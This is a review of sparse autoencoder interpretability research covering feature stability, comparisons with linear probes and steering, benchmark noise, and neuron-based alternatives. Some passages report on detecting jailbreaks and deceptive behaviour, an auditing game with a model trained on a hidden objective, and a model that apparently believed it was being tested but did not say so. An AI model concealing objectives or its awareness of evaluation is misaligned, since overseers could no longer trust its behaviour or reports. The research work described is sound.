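Features without a partner can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on the detection test. The feature assigned to it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something else. Shared features were easier to describe on average, but a single run evidently misses many clear features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses.

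*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that change from run to run still help with reconstruction, so they are not simply noise. Two runs may also describe the same plane with different pairs of directions, in which case no single feature matches even though the dictionaries contain much the same information. The study also found that allowing fewer active features makes TopK dictionaries agree more but reconstruct less well.

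### Archetypal dictionaries for images

Dictionaries for image models vary between runs too. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained each kind of dictionary four times on DINOv2 and measured stability as the average cosine similarity between matched features. TopK scored 0.54. They take this to mean, to a first approximation, that half of the concepts survive a new run. The average alone can't establish that, because it would be the same if every feature had turned by about 57 degrees.

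Their remedy is to tie the directions to the data. They sort all the patch vectors into 32,000 clusters and take the centre of each. Every feature direction must then be a weighted average of these centres, with weights that are never negative and add up to one:

$$D \;=\; WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of *C* is a cluster centre, each row of *W* holds the weights for one feature, and each row of *D* is the resulting direction. The extra term Λ lets each direction move a short distance from the weighted average of the centres, because reconstruction is worse without it. The encoder and the TopK rule stay the same. An archetypal feature therefore has to stay close to a mixture of real activations, whereas an ordinary feature can point where no activations lie.

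| Dictionary for DINOv2 | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| TopK | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU | 0.54 | 89.9% |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal | 0.93 | 89.3% |

Archetypal dictionaries appear much more stable than ordinary ones, with almost no drawback, and *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces this to their starting point. The cluster centres are the same in every run, and *W* initially assigns each feature to one centre. Two archetypal dictionaries are therefore identical before training begins, whereas ordinary dictionaries start from different random directions.

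To separate the effects, Brzozowski and Chung tracked the distance between two runs on Pythia-160M, where zero means that every feature has an exact counterpart. With the shared start, the distance between archetypal runs stayed at zero. With random starts, it fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK runs. In this test, the archetypal constraint made independent runs converge more slowly.

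Brzozowski and Chung also object to using cosine similarity, which measures angles from the origin and so exaggerates agreement when all the vectors lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. For DINOv2, the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.30 before subtracting the mean and about zero afterwards. Fel and colleagues describe standardising their data, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

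A fixed starting point can still be useful to a team that wants its feature labels to still apply after retraining, and the reason two dictionaries agree may not matter to that team. But agreement that was there from the start isn't evidence that the features belong to the image model.

The archetypal dictionaries also had advantages that don't depend on comparing runs. Fel and colleagues made four-object collages and tested whether single features could indicate which objects were present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal dictionary was right 94% of the time, compared with 81% for TopK. Among 16,000 features from DINOv2, they also found one for the shadows of dogs and one that activates on barbers but not on their customers.

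### Removing matched features from an image model

Two features can have nearly the same direction but activate on different patches, in which case removing one would not have the same effect as removing the other. Li therefore removed each feature from one layer of an image encoder, separately removed the matching feature found in another run's dictionary, and compared the two changes in the encoder's final output on 500 photographs. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. For example, a pair would just pass if the second change had the same direction as the first but was half as large.

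Each setting had five dictionaries. Li sampled 128 features from each and matched them with features in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs.

| Encoder, layer, number of features | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 | 52% | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 | 79% | 70% | 58% |

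In each setting, Li tested 3,200 pairs with a random-direction dictionary, and none passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners among the trained features, either. The agreement between trained dictionaries is therefore real, but it varies a lot. A fourth setting, which Li used to develop the test, helps to explain why. With 6,144 features at layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed. Halving the dictionary raised this to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. The effect of dictionary size agrees with the finding on text that larger dictionaries are less consistent.

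One feature might correspond to several features in the other dictionary, as feature splitting would predict. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the features in the other dictionary to each original feature. At layer 6 this raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345, and it almost never made a pair with low cosines pass. A fixed recombination of features therefore doesn't explain most of the failures.

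Comparing what two features add at the edited layer predicted the outcome for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs. The relative error at that layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where *c* is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity between their strengths across patches, and *r* is the overall size of the second feature's strengths divided by that of the first. Suppose two features have nearly the same direction, with *c* = 0.95, and equal overall size, so *r* = 1. If they activate on somewhat different patches, with ρ = 0.8, the error is 2 − 1.52 = 0.48 and the pair should fail. With ρ = 0.95 it would be about 0.20, and the pair should pass. This check takes far less compute than running the rest of the encoder, and it catches differences that a comparison of directions misses.

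The low pass rates may be partly due to how the dictionaries were trained. Each dictionary was trained on only 4,000 photographs, which for DINOv2 gave about a million vectors, each used about 80 times. At layer 6, the dictionaries also had 552 active features per patch. More data and stronger sparsity might raise agreement, since longer training and fewer active features raised it on text.

### Concepts that curve

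Disagreement between runs could also arise because a concept has no single direction to find. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, so that 23:00 lies next to midnight. The circle takes up a plane, and no direction in the plane stands for "time of day". An autoencoder that can use only one feature at a time has to cover the circle with several features, each for one stretch of the day. If all times are equally common, evenly spaced features give these results:

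| Features | Hours covered by each | Variance explained | Lowest possible cosine between matched features in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 71% | 0.50 |
| 6 | 4 | 91% | 0.87 |
| 12 | 2 | 98% | 0.97 |

The last column follows from the symmetry of the circle. Rotating all the features by the same angle doesn't change the loss, so the starting point of the first stretch is random. One run might have a feature for midnight to 08:00 and another a feature for 04:00 to noon. Both features would be easy to describe and would activate reliably, but their boundaries would come from the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different runs may divide up such non-linear features differently, which would explain part of the disagreement they found.

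Editing the features is more likely to reveal the problem than checking reconstruction. With two active features, four directions at right angles or opposite to one another can reproduce every point on the circle exactly. But raising the feature for one stretch of the circle pushes the point outwards, off the circle, instead of moving the time forward. Moving from 06:00 to 09:00 requires lowering one feature and raising another by matching amounts.

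Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies of cases that don't fit the assumption of separate directions, including Hindupur and colleagues (2025) and Costa and colleagues (2025). A single threshold cannot separate some concepts from others. If brightness increases along a line, for example, a feature that activates on medium brightness will also activate on high brightness, because it responds to everything beyond its threshold. Concepts may also need different numbers of dimensions, or interact. Under TopK, a concept that needs a plane uses more of the *k* active features than one that needs a line, which leaves fewer for everything else in the same patch.

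Researchers commonly aim for three properties: more features than dimensions, directions nearly at right angles, and few features used at a time. Chiaburu and colleagues add that these are at most necessary conditions for features that match human concepts. The twelve features for the time of day show why the properties aren't enough. They are sparse and outnumber the dimensions of their plane, but the model has only one concept there.

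### Hierarchies and matching pursuit

A hierarchy of concepts causes a different problem, called absorption. For example, "poodle" never appears without "dog", because every poodle is a dog. A standard encoder also computes all the feature strengths at once, so several similar features can respond to the same part of a vector.

Costa and colleagues' *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses an encoder based on matching pursuit, a classical method. At each step, the encoder selects the feature with the largest dot product, subtracts that feature's contribution from the vector, and repeats the process on the remainder. Suppose the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and the vector is (2, 0.5). The dot products are 2, 1.9 and 0.5. Keeping the two largest would select the first two features, which largely duplicate each other. Matching pursuit selects the first and subtracts (2,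 0), leaving (0, 0.5). The dot products are now 0, 0.3 and 0.5, so it selects the third feature and reconstructs the vector exactly. In a hierarchy, a general feature can therefore account for what all dogs share, and a later one for what distinguishes a poodle.

The evidence for these dictionaries on images is encouraging but limited. They found more features shared by pictures and text. They also had the best autointerpretability score in Chiaburu and colleagues' comparison, but only against dictionaries that were barely sparse. The encoder has to work through its features in sequence, so it lacks the single quick step that made autoencoders practical. These dictionaries still describe everything as a sum of directions, so they too would divide the time of day into stretches.

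Bhalla and colleagues (2026) go further and argue for analysing concept manifolds (curves, surfaces or their higher-dimensional equivalents) instead of single features. For the time of day, this would mean treating the twelve features as one group and looking for the circle they cover. Such a group might also be easier to reproduce, because two runs that divide the circle at different hours produce entirely different features that still lie in the same plane.

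## Comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods

A dictionary can be useful without matching the model's own concepts exactly, but training one takes a lot of compute, and simpler methods can often do the same job. Two standard ones are linear probes and difference-of-means steering vectors. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. A difference-of-means steering vector, as in the LLaVA experiments, is the average activation vector for inputs with some property minus the average for inputs without it.

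Both methods need labelled examples, though a few thousand can be enough. Training a dictionary requires no labels, but it takes millions or billions of activation vectors, and someone then has to work out what the features mean. The simpler methods are therefore a better starting point for anyone who already knows what to look for and has examples of it. Most comparisons published in 2025 tested whether dictionaries have some other advantage that makes up for the extra data and work.

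### Detecting a known concept

A probe trained on a few sparse autoencoder features might generalise better than a linear probe trained on the full activation vector. Suppose the harmful requests in a training set are all instructions, while many of the harmless ones are questions. The linear probe can use every dimension of the activation vector, so it may partly learn to detect question marks and then fail on harmful questions. The sparse probe uses only a few features, so it should be less likely to learn such accidental patterns if those features correspond to real concepts.

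In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 datasets. They made the task difficult by using few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Autoencoder features sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising early results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

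In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task in more depth, detecting prompts in which a user wants something harmful. They used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. It also included prompts that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

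The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC (the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature did much worse. A probe with about 20 features did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the dictionaries further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap.

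Part of the problem is that the dictionary discards relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse they did than probes on the original activations:

| Dictionary | Loss on training prompts | Loss on new prompts of the same kind | Loss on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
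| Gemma Scope, further trained on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 means that the probe puts about one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, instead of one in 1,000. This weakness barely showed on the familiar prompts.

Most other results on detection are similar. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes also beat features at detecting deceptive behaviour. Anthropic researchers, however, found that features were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse. They took each feature's highest strength in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is scattered over many tokens, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that this technique does not consistently beat a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

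The implications for dictionaries are less clear. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in an online exchange that even a perfect dictionary might not outperform simpler methods in such a comparison. The experiments test the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that hypothesis may be false. A commenter in the same discussion added that the model may represent harmful intent slightly differently from how the labels define it. A dictionary that captured the model's representation exactly would then perform worse than a probe trained on the labels, even though the dictionary would describe the model better.

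Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable. A large gap implies that the dictionary failed to isolate a concept people care about, whether because the model lacks it or because the autoencoder missed it. Either way, the linear probe is the better choice for someone who needs a detector.

### Steering towards a known concept

Wu and colleagues built *AxBench* (2025) to compare methods of steering language models and detecting concepts in them. They had a language model write responses to instructions, with and without a given concept, and told it to avoid copying words from the concept's definition. This makes it harder to succeed by matching keywords. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered models best, and difference-of-means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive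 at either task.

The result for steering depended partly on how the researchers chose the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and describe features, and steered almost as well as the benchmark's reference version of LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights. Dictionaries therefore contain better steering directions than the first comparison suggested. But a user with labelled data could also calculate a steering vector without a dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that, contrary to earlier work, steering may not require very sparse dictionaries.

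Simple steering has also done well in safety testing. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. He reports that simple activation steering on a Claude Sonnet model was more effective than complex methods.

In the best counterexample so far, Pach and colleagues edited LLaVA using sparse autoencoder features. The features removed concepts as often as difference-of-means did but preserved far more unrelated content. Features may therefore be worth trying when a steering vector works but alters too much unrelated content.

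### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Probes and steering vectors can only find a property that someone has chosen in advance. Defenders argue that dictionaries are mainly valuable for discovery, because an unsupervised method can find something that nobody had thought to label. Nanda agrees that this remains promising, but considers it a weaker claim than the original hope of a complete and precise decomposition.

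When Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the sparse autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the autoencoder with a linear probe, so the autoencoder also helped the probe, which later outperformed it. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

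Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single feature predicted grammatical correctness about as accurately as the official labels, because many of those labels were wrong. However, they could also find bad labels and accidental patterns without a dictionary, for instance by running a linear probe over general text and reading the passages that activated it most. This weakens the case for dictionaries, although a problem is easier to find with a second method once the first has revealed it.

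Marks draws a similar lesson from an auditing game in which teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good alternative to sparse autoencoders, which had seemed valuable in the game. But such a search requires access to the data, which an outside investigator may not have.

Besides discovery, Marks suggests using sparse autoencoders to remove features that a classifier shouldn't rely on. Suppose a classifier has to predict professions from short biographies, but all the doctors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women. Without examples of female doctors or male nurses, a probe can't separate profession from gender, but a person reading the classifier's features could recognise the ones for gender and remove them. Marks and colleagues did this successfully, though later work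 found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concedes that the task was easier than it seemed but maintains that harder cases will exist. Another participant in the exchange doubts that they will be common, since researchers could usually put the same effort into collecting the missing examples.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) presented a newer unsupervised alternative to dictionaries in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replacing the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activation vector in words, another tries to rebuild the vector from the description, and the two train together to reduce the error. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release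 to trace the model's unexpected replies in Russian to malformed training data, and also found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards only reconstruction, so a fluent description may be false, and the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

Using a dictionary to examine a dataset can take little work. Smith and colleagues point out that the accidental patterns are in the data, so a researcher can look for them with a small model that already has public dictionaries, such as Gemma 2, before training anything on a larger one. Training a new dictionary for this purpose would be much harder to justify.

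### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

Researchers might respond to these negative results by building better autoencoders, but they need reliable tests to tell which are better. Chanin's audit rejected two of SAEBench's tests. It also measured the noise in each test by running it five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary with different random seeds. The last column below gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise.

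| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading property, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Disrupting one class but not others, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last test, a single run could distinguish two dictionaries only if one scored nearly twice as high as the other. The most reliable test was the one with 113 datasets, from Kantamneni and colleagues' study, so their negative result is unlikely to be due to noisy measurement.

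To check whether repeatable tests also measure the right thing, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five kinds on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. When the test for removing a misleading property removed many features, autoencoders that scored higher tended to recover the known directions less well. Chanin couldn't check interpretability scores this way because the artificial directions have no meaning to describe.

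The tests also rank dictionaries differently. Among four very different autoencoders, the average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.44. Among four similar ones it was 0.08, so someone comparing small variations could find a test to support almost any of them.

Averages over a dictionary can also mislead, as Smith and colleagues illustrate with an extreme case. They imagine a dictionary of 16,384 features for 512 neurons whose activations are never negative. If 512 of the features copied the neurons, those features could reconstruct every vector perfectly, and the other 15,872 could each respond to one particular pair of words. About 97% of the features would then be easy to describe, but they would contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature activates, which would expose such a dictionary.

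### Classifying unfamiliar images

Rao and colleagues, who named CLIP's features with words, used those features to build concept-based image classifiers. They trained linear classifiers on the strengths of the features, so each prediction is a sum of contributions from named concepts, and a person can see whether "striped" or "fog" decided it. An ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's vectors doesn't provide this explanation, so a small loss of accuracy could be acceptable.

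*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tests how accurate such classifiers are on unfamiliar pictures. For each of three encoders, the researchers trained two linear classifiers on ImageNet. One used the encoder's final vector for each picture, and the other used the feature strengths from an autoencoder with eight times as many features as the vector has numbers. They then tested both classifiers on pictures of the same classes from four other collections. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with the vectors and then with the features.

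| Test pictures | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2, 83.8 | 79.7, 81.9 | 80.1, 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0, 75.5 | 70.2, 72.5 | 68.6, 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2, 63.4 | 53.5, 53.8 | 28.8, 25.4 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 58.2, 61.8 | 42.1, 39.6 | 5.0, 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2, 66.3 | 57.5, 55.8 | 27.3, 23.2 |

Features improved generalisation to unfamiliar data in only five of the 12 comparisons, though the paper concludes that they help. Average accuracy across the four unfamiliar collections fell slightly for DINOv2 and CLIP and by three points for ResNet. The largest single change was DINOv2's drop of almost nine points on artistic pictures. The autoencoders' narrow training on ImageNet may explain these drops.

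Sparsity probably accounts for some of the gains, because autoencoders trained without a sparsity penalty did only about as well as the original vectors. But the researchers note that more careful tuning might improve the ordinary classifiers, and that training the autoencoder on ImageNet first may make ImageNet's classes easier to learn. The results support using features to explain a classifier's decisions with little loss of accuracy on familiar pictures, but they give no general reason to expect better performance on unfamiliar ones.

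The same study also tested whether autoencoders trained without labels learn features that match categories. ImageNet's classes belong to a hierarchy in which several species come under "whale", for example. At layer 36 of DINOv2, 90 features were active on every class in some broader category and on no others. These categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. Across all 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 features covered at least 99% of the classes in their category, compared with six of the same number of random directions and none of the encoder's own 61,440 coordinates. A feature active on only one class automatically has full coverage, so these totals may overstate how many features match broad categories. A probe could also learn any of these categories, but it would need labelled examples. The matching features are a tiny share of the total, and none of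 the named categories is surprising.

### Steering an image generator through its prompt

For image generation, the researchers trained a dictionary on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Their edits therefore changed how the generator represented the prompt, whereas Surkov and colleagues edited the picture as it formed. Raising a feature could add sunglasses, make a person look elderly or turn a picture into anime.

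To measure the effect, the researchers used CLIP to compare pictures with prompts for 100 prompt-attribute pairs. Edited pictures had a similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the same prompt with the attribute added. The difference is statistically significant, but the researchers don't report how similar unedited pictures were to the prompt with the attribute added, and adding a word might raise the similarity for those too. Unedited pictures had a higher similarity to the original prompt, 0.264, so the edits seem to have lost some of what the user asked for.

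The study doesn't compare steering with the obvious alternative of typing "sunglasses" into the prompt. Steering was also much harder in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines three text encoders, and many features in its dictionary had no recognisable meaning. A dictionary may still help with attributes that are hard to put into words or need fine adjustment, but this experiment doesn't test either.

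### Going back to neurons

The simplest alternative to a dictionary is to use the model's own neurons. In 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on them too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata returns to InceptionV1, the network with the neuron for cats and cars. Cammarata attributes its confusing neurons to flaws in the network's later layers and weak tools for studying them, rather than to superposition. In image models with improved designs, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

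Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggest that about 90% of neurons have one main role when positive and negative activations are counted separately. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also find that MLP neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. The essay that this study accompanies is presented as a working hypothesis, and some of the excitement about it went beyond the evidence. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers the work important but points out that the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% interpretable neurons is based on figures that are not directly comparable.

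Shone and Dunlap (2026) ran a more practical test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, written during a fellowship at Anthropic. They chose neurons by the text that activates them and by what each adds to the model's output, without a dictionary or labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

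If these results hold up, neurons are a serious alternative to dictionaries for discovering features, as probes are for detecting them. The case for a dictionary would then be strongest where there are no neurons to read, as in the residual stream or CLIP's final image vectors, where individual coordinates need not mean anything.

### How laboratories use the method now

Google DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders after its negative results in 2025, though it kept them as one tool among several. Smith and colleagues had never expected one experiment to settle the matter. They also cited failures at steering and unlearning, known faults such as absorption, and the difficulty of finding convincing successes. One of the few clear successes was preventing a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, which they considered a niche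 case. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's broader move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards problems whose solutions it can test on current ones.

Anthropic has made a similar change. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitoring their internal activity matters more. Another is the need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour, where it matters what the model was representing when it acted.

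Anthropic has continued to work on features despite this change in priorities. The May edition of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a way to use features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which features will steer a model. That could help because many clear features have no useful effect. The June edition introduced turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, which researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed.

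OpenAI has recently seemed more interested in models that people can read without a separate dictionary. Its researchers trained the weight-sparse transformers of 2025. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons.
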